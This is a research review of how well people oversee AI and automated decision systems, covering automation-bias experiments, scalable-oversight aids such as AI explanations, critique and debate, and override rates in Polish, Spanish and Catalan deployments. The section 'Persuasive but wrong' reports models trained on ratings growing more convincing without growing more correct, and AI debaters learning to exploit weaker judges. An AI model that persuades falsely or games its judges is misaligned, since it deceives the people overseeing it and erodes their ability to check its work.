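Kim and colleagues tested false alarms but not aneurysms that the tool missed, and many of their readers assumed that a commercial product would miss very few. A breast-screening experiment suggests that this assumption is dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten screening readers from Britain's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that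 the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. These readers were practising professionals, so the ability to notice an omission may well be different from the ability to reject a false alarm. An expert can recognise a harmless loop in a blood vessel when she looks at a spot the tool has marked, but she has no particular reason to look at a tumour it has left unmarked.

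The advantage of experience was less certain among radiographers, the staff who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, each of whom judged three of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. A real AI model that had done well in the laboratory was right on only 12 of the 21. Where the model was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0 to 49.4 percent after they saw its output, and the qualified radiographers' fell from 68.6 to 64.3 percent. Where it was right, the students' accuracy rose by 13 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by nearly 15.

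Qualified staff thus got the full benefit of good advice and less than half the harm of bad advice. But the groups' differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and more than 40 percent of participants took the test on a phone. The firmer result is that students changed their minds about a third of the time after seeing the model's diagnosis, compared with a fifth for the radiographers.

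In the same study, before they saw any advice, participants were right 62 percent of the time on the examinations that the model got wrong, and only 49 percent of the time on those it got right. The model was failing on cases that people found comparatively easy. Participants could therefore have caught some of its errors, but seeing its advice made them less accurate on those cases.

### Errors in plain sight

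Wrong answers are hard to recognise on a scan, so an expert who follows one may not realise it is wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers the information they needed to spot the error. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The exercise had either four correct answers, for a fair mark of 8, or one, for a fair mark of 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an AI system had.

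When the suggested mark was too low, teachers' final marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had suggested the mark and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. Leaving the suggested 5 unchanged would have put them 3 points away, so both groups closed roughly half the gap. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the remaining gap by 0.3 points, or 22 percent of the gap under the human label. When the suggested mark was too high, the label made no detectable difference.

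Some of the remaining gap may be honest disagreement about what the work deserved, but that should be equally common under both labels. The teachers had all the knowledge they needed, since working out the fair mark only required counting the correct answers. They still left part of the error uncorrected, and left more of it when they thought a machine had made it.

The reason they did so is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability, but this is hard to reconcile with their own finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. The label also had a modest effect compared with the wrong mark itself. Sánchez reports that in an earlier experiment on physicians by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), the same incorrect advice did similar damage whether it seemed to come from an AI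 or a human expert. Part of what is called automation bias may just be the ordinary difficulty of disagreeing with advice.

### A system that gets worse

In all these experiments, the reviewer had to catch individual errors. An overseer may also have to notice that a system has stopped working, as the benefits agency's scoring system might after the rules change.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but had edited its advice so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second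 ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an additional clue that something was badly wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. The recordings had not become harder, because the participants who also judged them unaided did about equally well throughout. When the researchers asked general questions afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed it becoming less reliable.

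Accounting for work experience did not change the results, which seems at odds with the studies of radiologists. The difference may come from what counted as experience. Only 11 participants were experienced doctors, they came from many specialties, and on average the group rated its own skill at listening to hearts as middling. Years in medicine are a poor substitute for years at the particular task, and a manager choosing reviewers could easily confuse the two.

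The trial also tested a popular remedy by having half the participants record their own verdict before seeing the AI's, on the theory that people who have already formed a view are harder to sway. It did not help overall. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, those who had judged first were right 52 percent of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the advice from the start. Their confidence in their own verdicts fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had been promised 96 percent accuracy took each disagreement as evidence against themselves.

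*Beyond AI advice* had found that people and AI did better when they judged separately, but it combined their answers, whereas participants here could abandon their own. To benefit from an independent opinion, an agency may therefore need to keep the first verdict on file and send disagreements to someone else.

It may be unfair to expect a reviewer to notice such a decline. A fall from 90 to 60 percent means three more wrong answers in ten, but a doctor who doesn't learn the true diagnosis can't count the errors. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions because they can monitor patterns across many patients. An analyst who checked 100 cases from each period against confirmed diagnoses would be very unlikely to miss a drop of that size.

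### Knowing about AI

Experience with the subject gives only partial protection, and knowledge of AI might supply the rest. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm, people with a little more relied on it too heavily, and the overreliance levelled off among those with the most. Few people in that last group were real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

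*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Both groups did the same task. They had seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group. These rates appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

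The cadets were about half as likely as the public to be misled, but it is hard to say why. They scored much higher on AI background and got 77 percent right in the practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public, but neither measure predicted errors in the regression. Other differences between the groups could also explain the gap. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar, and an army academy selects and motivates people differently from a general survey. Kahn and colleagues favour training as the explanation but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

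Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent) as when it was still being tested (4.6 percent). The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 percent), which suggests that the cadets showed better judgement in this respect. But a manager without technical skill could also give more weight to a tested system.

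Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. That conclusion looks shaky because they counted a participant as rejecting correct advice if she did not switch to it. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had, so it seems to include people whose first answer was already right. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept her answer would then be counted as averse to algorithms.

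Being comfortable with technology does not help people catch wrong advice either, and may make them worse at it. In the Greek experiment, the AI label increased the error on harsh marks by about half a point among teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly, and had little effect among the rest. Younger teachers and those with postgraduate degrees showed the same pattern. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the estimates for some of these groups overlap.

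A more direct test, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The loss on the three cases with planted errors was presumably about twice that, since the advice on the other three was unaltered.

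The course evidently did not fully protect these physicians from wrong automated advice. It may still have helped, but the trial cannot show whether it did because, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group for comparison.

These studies also measure something quite different from the system expertise that matters to the benefits agency. Doctors who take a general course learn that language models make mistakes, but not which three of six answers are mistaken. The index of AI background that Kahn and colleagues used counts having heard about AI from friends or read about it in the news. The agency's analyst knows that one particular model scores people with irregular earnings too high, and she can pull the records to prove it. None of these experiments gave anyone that kind of knowledge, so they provide little evidence about how much it helps.

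### The person and the system against the system alone

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

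On this evidence, whether a person's expertise helps depends on how it compares with the system's. A caseworker with 20 years' experience may be the best in the office and still make the results worse if the software is better than she is at that particular judgement. The pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved a lot since then, so people are probably now worse than the software at more of these tasks.

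Later trials partly confirm the pattern. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI scored 90 percent, but participants using it scored 81 percent. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model now long superseded, had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. The model alone scored 92 percent.

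The results from the later blocks of the heart-sound trial are less encouraging than the meta-analysis. Once the AI had become worse than the participants, the two together should have done better than either alone. They did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided, so patients would have been better off with the system switched off. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together outperform the AI, or if they at least do no worse than the person alone. Their participants failed the first standard while the AI was working well and the second after it got worse.

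The value of human oversight depends on which outputs people correct as well as how many. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment at ETH Zurich in which 292 online participants made predictions using a recommendation from either an algorithm or an equally accurate person. Some participants could adjust the recommendation, while others had to accept it unchanged. Participants chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, and the option to adjust raised that share by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and predictions were worse when adjustments were allowed. The participants weren't experts, so the result may not hold for caseworkers. Still, it suggests that adding a human check can make a system more acceptable while making its predictions less accurate.

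The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from real breast screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading detected 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent for standard reading by two radiologists, and was just as good at clearing healthy women. But the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the AI.

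### From the laboratory to the office

Experimenters make their systems wrong far more often than an agency would knowingly accept in a product it bought. The suggestions were wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, nine of 21 X-ray examinations and, for the physicians who received altered advice, half the written cases. Experimenters do this to keep the number of cases manageable, since at an error rate of 2 percent a radiologist would have to read 600 images to encounter 12 errors.

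It isn't clear which way this distorts the results. Frequent errors may put people on their guard. In the radiography study, average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 after only three examinations. People have less reason to be wary when a system is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that consistently accurate automation led to more automation bias than automation of varying accuracy. Reviewers in an office may therefore be less alert than the participants were. But a radiologist with a real patient has earlier images, a medical history and a colleague to ask, and she knows a mistake could hurt someone.

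The errors were often artificial. Researchers chose the wrong mammogram ratings and the mark of 5 out of 10 rather than taking them from an AI, so these errors may have been easier or harder to spot than a real system's mistakes. The brain-scan and radiography studies avoided this problem by using the output of actual software, but this limited them to whatever errors the software made.

The experiments were also short. The median cadet finished in 12 minutes, and Rainey and colleagues designed their survey to take about 15. Over months of use, a reviewer might learn where a system tends to fail, or might stop checking its advice. Experiments this short cannot distinguish between those outcomes.

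The participants also worked without the pressures of an organisation. They had no queue of cases waiting and no savings target, and no superior had to decide whether to believe them. Two readers in the brain-scan study, however, told Kim and colleagues that at work they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a finding, and that the radiologist then has to justify disagreeing with it. In such cases, the patient has the extra scan even though the expert has recognised the error.

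## Experiments: whether aids can stand in for missing expertise

Experience and general AI training gave people only partial protection against wrong automated advice. A manager with no technical staff might hope to get the missing knowledge from software. The scoring system could explain its outputs, or a second AI could write a critique of them. Two AIs could argue for and against an output in front of her, or an AI assistant could check the first system and report to her. Her problem is an example of what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do.

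Experimenters test these aids much as they test expertise, with an AI that is sometimes wrong, but most of their participants are not experts. The most important result for oversight is how people do on the questions the AI gets wrong. An aid that only makes people agree more often with a usually correct AI will raise their average score without making them better at catching its errors.

### Explanations and evidence

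An explanation is probably the easiest aid to get, since the supplier can build it into the product. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms with AI suggestions, about a quarter of them wrong. In one study, some radiologists saw only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap of the suspicious areas, and some got both the heatmap and a list of the features behind the suggestion, such as the shape and density of a mass. In a second study, everyone got the full explanation, and some first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls or both. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, whatever explanation or video they had seen. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, so heatmaps from a real system might work better or worse. Still, a manager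 who can't read a mammogram is unlikely to get more from a heatmap than these specialists did.

Other kinds of help do better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people recruited online check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers showed different parts of this output to separate groups and scored everyone against labels from high-quality human raters. They focused on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about. The AI was right on about 60 percent of these, and unaided participants were right on 69 percent.

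When the AI was right, participants who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct up to 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for unaided participants. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided participants, so their overall accuracy did not measurably improve. Participants who saw only the search results and quotations were correct 79 percent of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for unaided participants, so the quotations did not make them noticeably better at rejecting the AI's errors. Their overall accuracy still rose to 73 percent, the only significant improvement among the nine versions tried. Withholding the verdict thus seems to have worked better than asking physicians to form a view first, though the tasks were very different.

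Even that benefit disappeared once the same pool of participants had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75 to 83 percent. The quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence score made people less accurate than no help. An aid that helps new staff may therefore make them less accurate a few months later.

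Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a similar aid on harder questions, from graduate-level science to detecting deception. Participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On questions where the AI was unsure, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's own 37.7 percent. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Participants tended to favor the first answer even when the second was correct.

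Xu and colleagues also had the AI break each question into parts and ask people only about the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 42 points on science questions. The test had only 122 questions, so the figures for each type are rough. The method did not help with detecting deception. When the AI was given a conversation about gardening, it produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A layperson who relies on software to divide up a problem may not notice that it has left out an essential part.

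The most encouraging result comes from a court task. When a defendant in a debt case doesn't respond, a California court can rule for the debt collector by default only if the filing meets a list of legal requirements. Research attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking each case. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 real cases, either alone or with an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant gave a verdict, an explanation and a quotation that the student could look up in the filing. At least three trained annotators had independently labelled every case, and the majority label counted as correct. Students with the assistant judged about 94 percent of requirements correctly, against 88 percent for those without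 it, and were a quarter faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few on requirements that unaided students judged correctly.

A person can check a quoted date much faster than she can find it in 55 pages, without knowing how a language model works. The law students had some subject expertise, which a manager from another sector might lack, but they needed no system expertise. An assistant that quotes the payslip explaining a discrepancy could help a caseworker at the benefits agency in the same way. The manager's problem with irregular earnings is different, because no document in any claimant's file shows that the score is eight points too high.

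### Debate and critique

Irving and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method, debate, in 2018. Two equally able AI systems get opposite answers to defend and exchange arguments for a fixed number of rounds. A judge who knows less than either system then decides which answer is right. Researchers hope that each system will expose false arguments by the other that the judge would have missed. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single AI that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

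Debate's early successes depended on giving the debaters information the judge did not have. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this situation. But a debater who quotes the decisive passage mainly gives the judge access to it. The benefits manager already has access to every claim and to the supplier's test report, but lacks the skill to interpret them. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI models as judges and gave the debaters no extra information, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

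Carro and colleagues tested people who lacked knowledge of the subject rather than access to a text. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, such as supersonic airliners. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to hold a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words each, and the participant chose again. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser instead.

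| What participants received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided advice | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate (group that later discussed it with other people) | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate (group that later discussed it with two AIs) | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the gain in the second row was statistically significant. That group happened to start well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so its 16-point gain probably overstates how much debate adds. The three groups that read a debate ended with accuracy between 54 and 63 percent. Debate therefore seems to help people who lack knowledge, but they were still wrong about four times in ten. Discussing the debate afterwards added little or nothing. Combining people's separate votes worked better, reaching 65 percent accuracy when more confident votes were given more weight.

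The other evidence on human judges is mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about COVID-19, debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percent, while one-sided advice lowered it by 1.3 percent. Among other aids, Jain and colleagues tried a short debate that showed participants the AI's case for each verdict side by side. These participants did no better than unaided ones, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, and may have ignored both cases.

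A closer test of judges who lack skill used AI models as the judges, so its results may not apply to people. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model read the problem, the solution and the critic's response, then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers checked its verdict against test cases or a hidden answer. Adding the critic improved judging in three of five model pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In one of those three, the judge could solve only 12.5 percent of the puzzles itself, while the stronger model could solve 62.5 percent.

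The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In a programming problem, an objection might be an input on which the code fails. A judge can work through that input even if it couldn't have found it. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the judges did much less checking once a critic was involved. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

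If the rule holds for people, a critique will help the benefits manager only with objections she can check herself, such as one about the dates in the test file. With other objections, she is in the same position as Goldman's novice. She probably doesn't need the full debate in either case, since a single critique gave most of the benefit and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

### Persuasive but wrong

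An aid that can convince people of the truth may also convince them of something false. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Khan and colleagues found judges agreed more often with a one-sided adviser when it was stronger. Since the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, the judges became less accurate as it got stronger.

Training can push a commercial assistant to defend false answers, even though nobody instructs it to. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers that look right to the raters. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that this training could make a model more convincing to human evaluators without making it more correct.

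Later work has found a similar problem with AI judges. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They also cite a more hopeful result from Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that training through debate led to less gaming of the reward than standard training on AI feedback. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind argues for giving human raters AI help but warns that raters who get the answer along with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

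The benefits agency's supplier might tune its assistant on caseworkers' ratings. If the ratings then rose, the answers might be more accurate or only more convincing, and the caseworkers would have difficulty telling which. The agency could find out by comparing the assistant's answers with investigators' findings on claims already settled.

### Judgement without an answer key

Most of these experiments used questions that someone could settle by looking up a fact or running a test. Managers also rely on technical staff for judgements that are harder to settle, such as whether a proposed test of the scoring system is worth running. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, examined whether AI models could make such judgements by asking them which of two AI safety research proposals was better.

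Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that researchers had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart. To estimate human performance, they drew scores from the researchers in the other discussion pair, and these scores favoured the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, favoured the higher-scored proposal 60 percent of the time, and almost no model did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

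With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so it is hard to tell which models are better. The right answers are also only the researchers' opinions, and the researchers agreed with one another just 53 percent of the time before discussion. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to *TASTE* that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had done little reasoning and could not search the web. The researchers and the model might both have done better with more time and better tools. The result is still a poor basis for letting an AI decide which technical proposals an agency should fund.

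AI does much better when it can run experiments and see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model chose experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best expert attempts using less than half as much computing for its experiments, although the margin of error was wide. The two benchmarks measure different skills, so feedback may not be the only reason for the contrast. But they suggest that an AI assistant is currently more useful for investigating a suspected fault than for deciding which suspicions to investigate.

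### Who checks the aid

Unlike a pair of overworked analysts, an assistant can read all 10,000 claims and direct people to the cases that need human review. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker, working alone, was right on 87.7 percent of the full set of sentences. Accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when people who were given its quotations judged the 280 sentences about which it was least confident, about 15 percent of the total, and their majority verdict replaced its own.

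Sending the questions the AI is less certain about to people works only if the AI tends to be unsure when it is wrong. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not predict its accuracy, and across all their tasks, sending the less certain questions to people raised accuracy by just 0.4 points. The manager can't tell from the confidence scores alone whether they are informative. Someone has to check a sample of them against correct answers.

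Having another AI check the first one doesn't avoid this. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. A person still has to find out how often the checker is wrong and on which cases, and test it again when the rules, the claimants or the software change.

That is much less work than reviewing every decision, and the strongest argument for using aids is that they let a few experts support many non-experts. But the experts are still necessary. Before any law student could use the Los Angeles assistant, lawyers and court staff had to agree on detailed guidelines, annotators had to label 188 cases several times, and the developers had to refine its instructions on 20 of those cases. If the benefits manager bought a similar assistant and let her analysts go, she would still get a recommendation and a quotation for every claim, but she would have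 little chance of noticing when they stopped being reliable.

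## Records of deployed systems: how often reviewers overrule and whether they keep their skill

In the experiments, researchers knew which outputs were wrong because they had planted or checked the errors. An agency that runs a scoring system usually doesn't know, but it may have a log of every result its staff changed. The override rates from such logs are real, but they are weaker evidence about the reviewers than they seem. Critics of automated decisions often quote them, and tend to treat a low rate as proof that the reviewers have stopped reviewing.

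### Poland's unemployment profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, reconstruct the scoring from documents that a campaign group won in court. The software scored the answers to 24 questions from 0 to 8 points each and added up the points. A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, and a total above 59 put them in the third, for people with supposedly the poorest prospects. Women started with one point because of their sex. People in the third profile lost access to the ordinary training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs, and job centres rarely ran the programmes meant to replace them.

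The counsellors who conducted the interviews could change the profile. According to ministry figures reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, 49.3 percent of them had done so at least once, but only 0.58 percent of all profiles were changed. So the counsellors knew about the option, but hardly any of them used it regularly.

Counsellors had little time to overrule a profile. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. That December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. Counsellors also had to type a justification if they changed a profile, but not if they accepted it, and an on-screen message warned them that the system registered all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, which gives the override rate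 more loosely as just under 1 in 100, adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

The 0.58 percent covers only changes made after the software had calculated the profile, so it also leaves out much of what the counsellors did. They asked open questions and then had to fit each reply to a fixed list that the unemployed person couldn't see. The list of obstacles to finding work had 22 options, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor told the researchers that for a homeless person she might tick "too much competition", or a lack of job-seeking skills if the trouble was personal hygiene. Each option carried its own points, so she could affect the profile without overriding it.

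Staff could correct the profiling case by case but left more than 99 percent of its results unchanged, even though many job centres were dissatisfied with it. According to AlgorithmWatch, the government's own evaluation found that 44 percent of job centres considered the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed. The national audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) recounts how the government withdrew it after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds. Campaigners and auditors also helped bring about the withdrawal.

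Automation bias may not explain this figure, because the counsellors' workload and the paperwork could have produced it even if none of them trusted the software. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same tool, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected such circumstances. It groups the influences on Polish staff into policy, organisational, professional and technological ones.

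### Risk scores in Spain, Catalonia and the United States

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. In *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), Eticas, which audits algorithms, describes the version then in use. The Interior Ministry had refused Eticas access to the data. An officer recorded whether each of 35 risk indicators was present, and the software weighted them and assigned one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", which determined how much protection the woman got. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, and in 95 percent of cases they kept it as it was.

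The 95 percent figure appears in three sources, but they may all rely on a single old count. Eticas took it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, which predates the questionnaire that Eticas examined by five years. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure for a report that The Star carried as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) repeats the figure and credits Eticas. At one point Eticas also describes it as 95 percent of officers, which is a different claim. The Polish figures show how much the two measures can differ, since half of the counsellors there had changed something.

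Spanish officers had their own reasons to leave a score unchanged. VioGén's designers set the boundaries between risk levels partly to match the resources available for protection, so an officer who raises one woman's level uses police time that others may need. Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload.

Unlike the Polish system, VioGén has left some record of what happened afterwards. According to the Interior Ministry, about 8 percent of the women it scored at negligible risk and 14 percent of those at low risk reported further harm. Partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. The Times looked at a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that 55 of the victims had scored negligible or low. (Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, apparently by pairing the count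 from the review with the total number of deaths.)

The score put 55 of the 98 victims (56 percent) in the two lowest risk levels, which got the least help. In 2021, those levels held 87 percent of all active cases. If that share is roughly right for the years of the killings, women at the three higher levels were about five times as likely to be killed as women at the lower two, even though they had more protection. The score evidently helps distinguish more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones.

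None of this settles whether the officers were right to keep the scores, because the published figures don't separate the scores they kept from the ones they raised. By the time the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced a successor, VioGén-2, the old system had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women. The ministry could presumably use those records to compare women with the same original score, looking at those whose level an officer had raised and those whose level stood. If the first group suffered more violence despite the extra protection, the officers were seeing something that the questionnaire missed. Ministry sources dismissed the Eticas audit as lacking rigour because it relied on only 31 interviews, according to an elDiario.es report in the AI Incident Database. The complaint about the sample is fair, but the ministry had also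 turned down Eticas's offer of a free internal audit.

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Professionals in the justice system make the final decision, and they appear to agree with the algorithm in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, which gives no percentage. Eticas reports that in a sample of 410 prisoners on temporary release, 42.7 percent of those rated at medium or high risk of a violent offence did not reoffend, while Catalan officials told the newspaper Ara that the tool's success rate was between 75 and 80 percent. Both figures can be true, because a tool that is often wrong about the people it flags may still be right about most prisoners if it flags only a few.

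American judges have far more authority than a job-centre counsellor and often depart from the scores they receive. Several states gave judges risk scores for defendants awaiting trial in the hope of jailing fewer of them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that detention fell little or not at all, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the recommendations. It cites a study of Kentucky by Alex Albright, in which judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and the racial gap in detention widened. How often reviewers overrule a system therefore doesn't by itself show how good their oversight is.

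### What an override rate can and cannot show

The Polish counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles. If the software had put 0.6 percent of people in the wrong profile, they could have caught nearly every error. If it had put 10 percent in the wrong profile, they could have caught at most 5.8 percent of the errors, even if every change they made was right. The log would look the same in both cases. In general, if reviewers change a share r of all outputs and a share p is wrong, they can catch at most r/p of the errors. The manager can calculate r from her records, but she has to find p some other way.

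This ceiling is the most useful thing she can learn from an override rate. If her analysts check a random sample of claims and find that 5 percent of scores are badly wrong, while caseworkers change 1 percent, she knows without judging any claims herself that the caseworkers miss at least four in five errors. But if caseworkers change 5 percent, the ceiling is 100 percent and she learns nothing from it.

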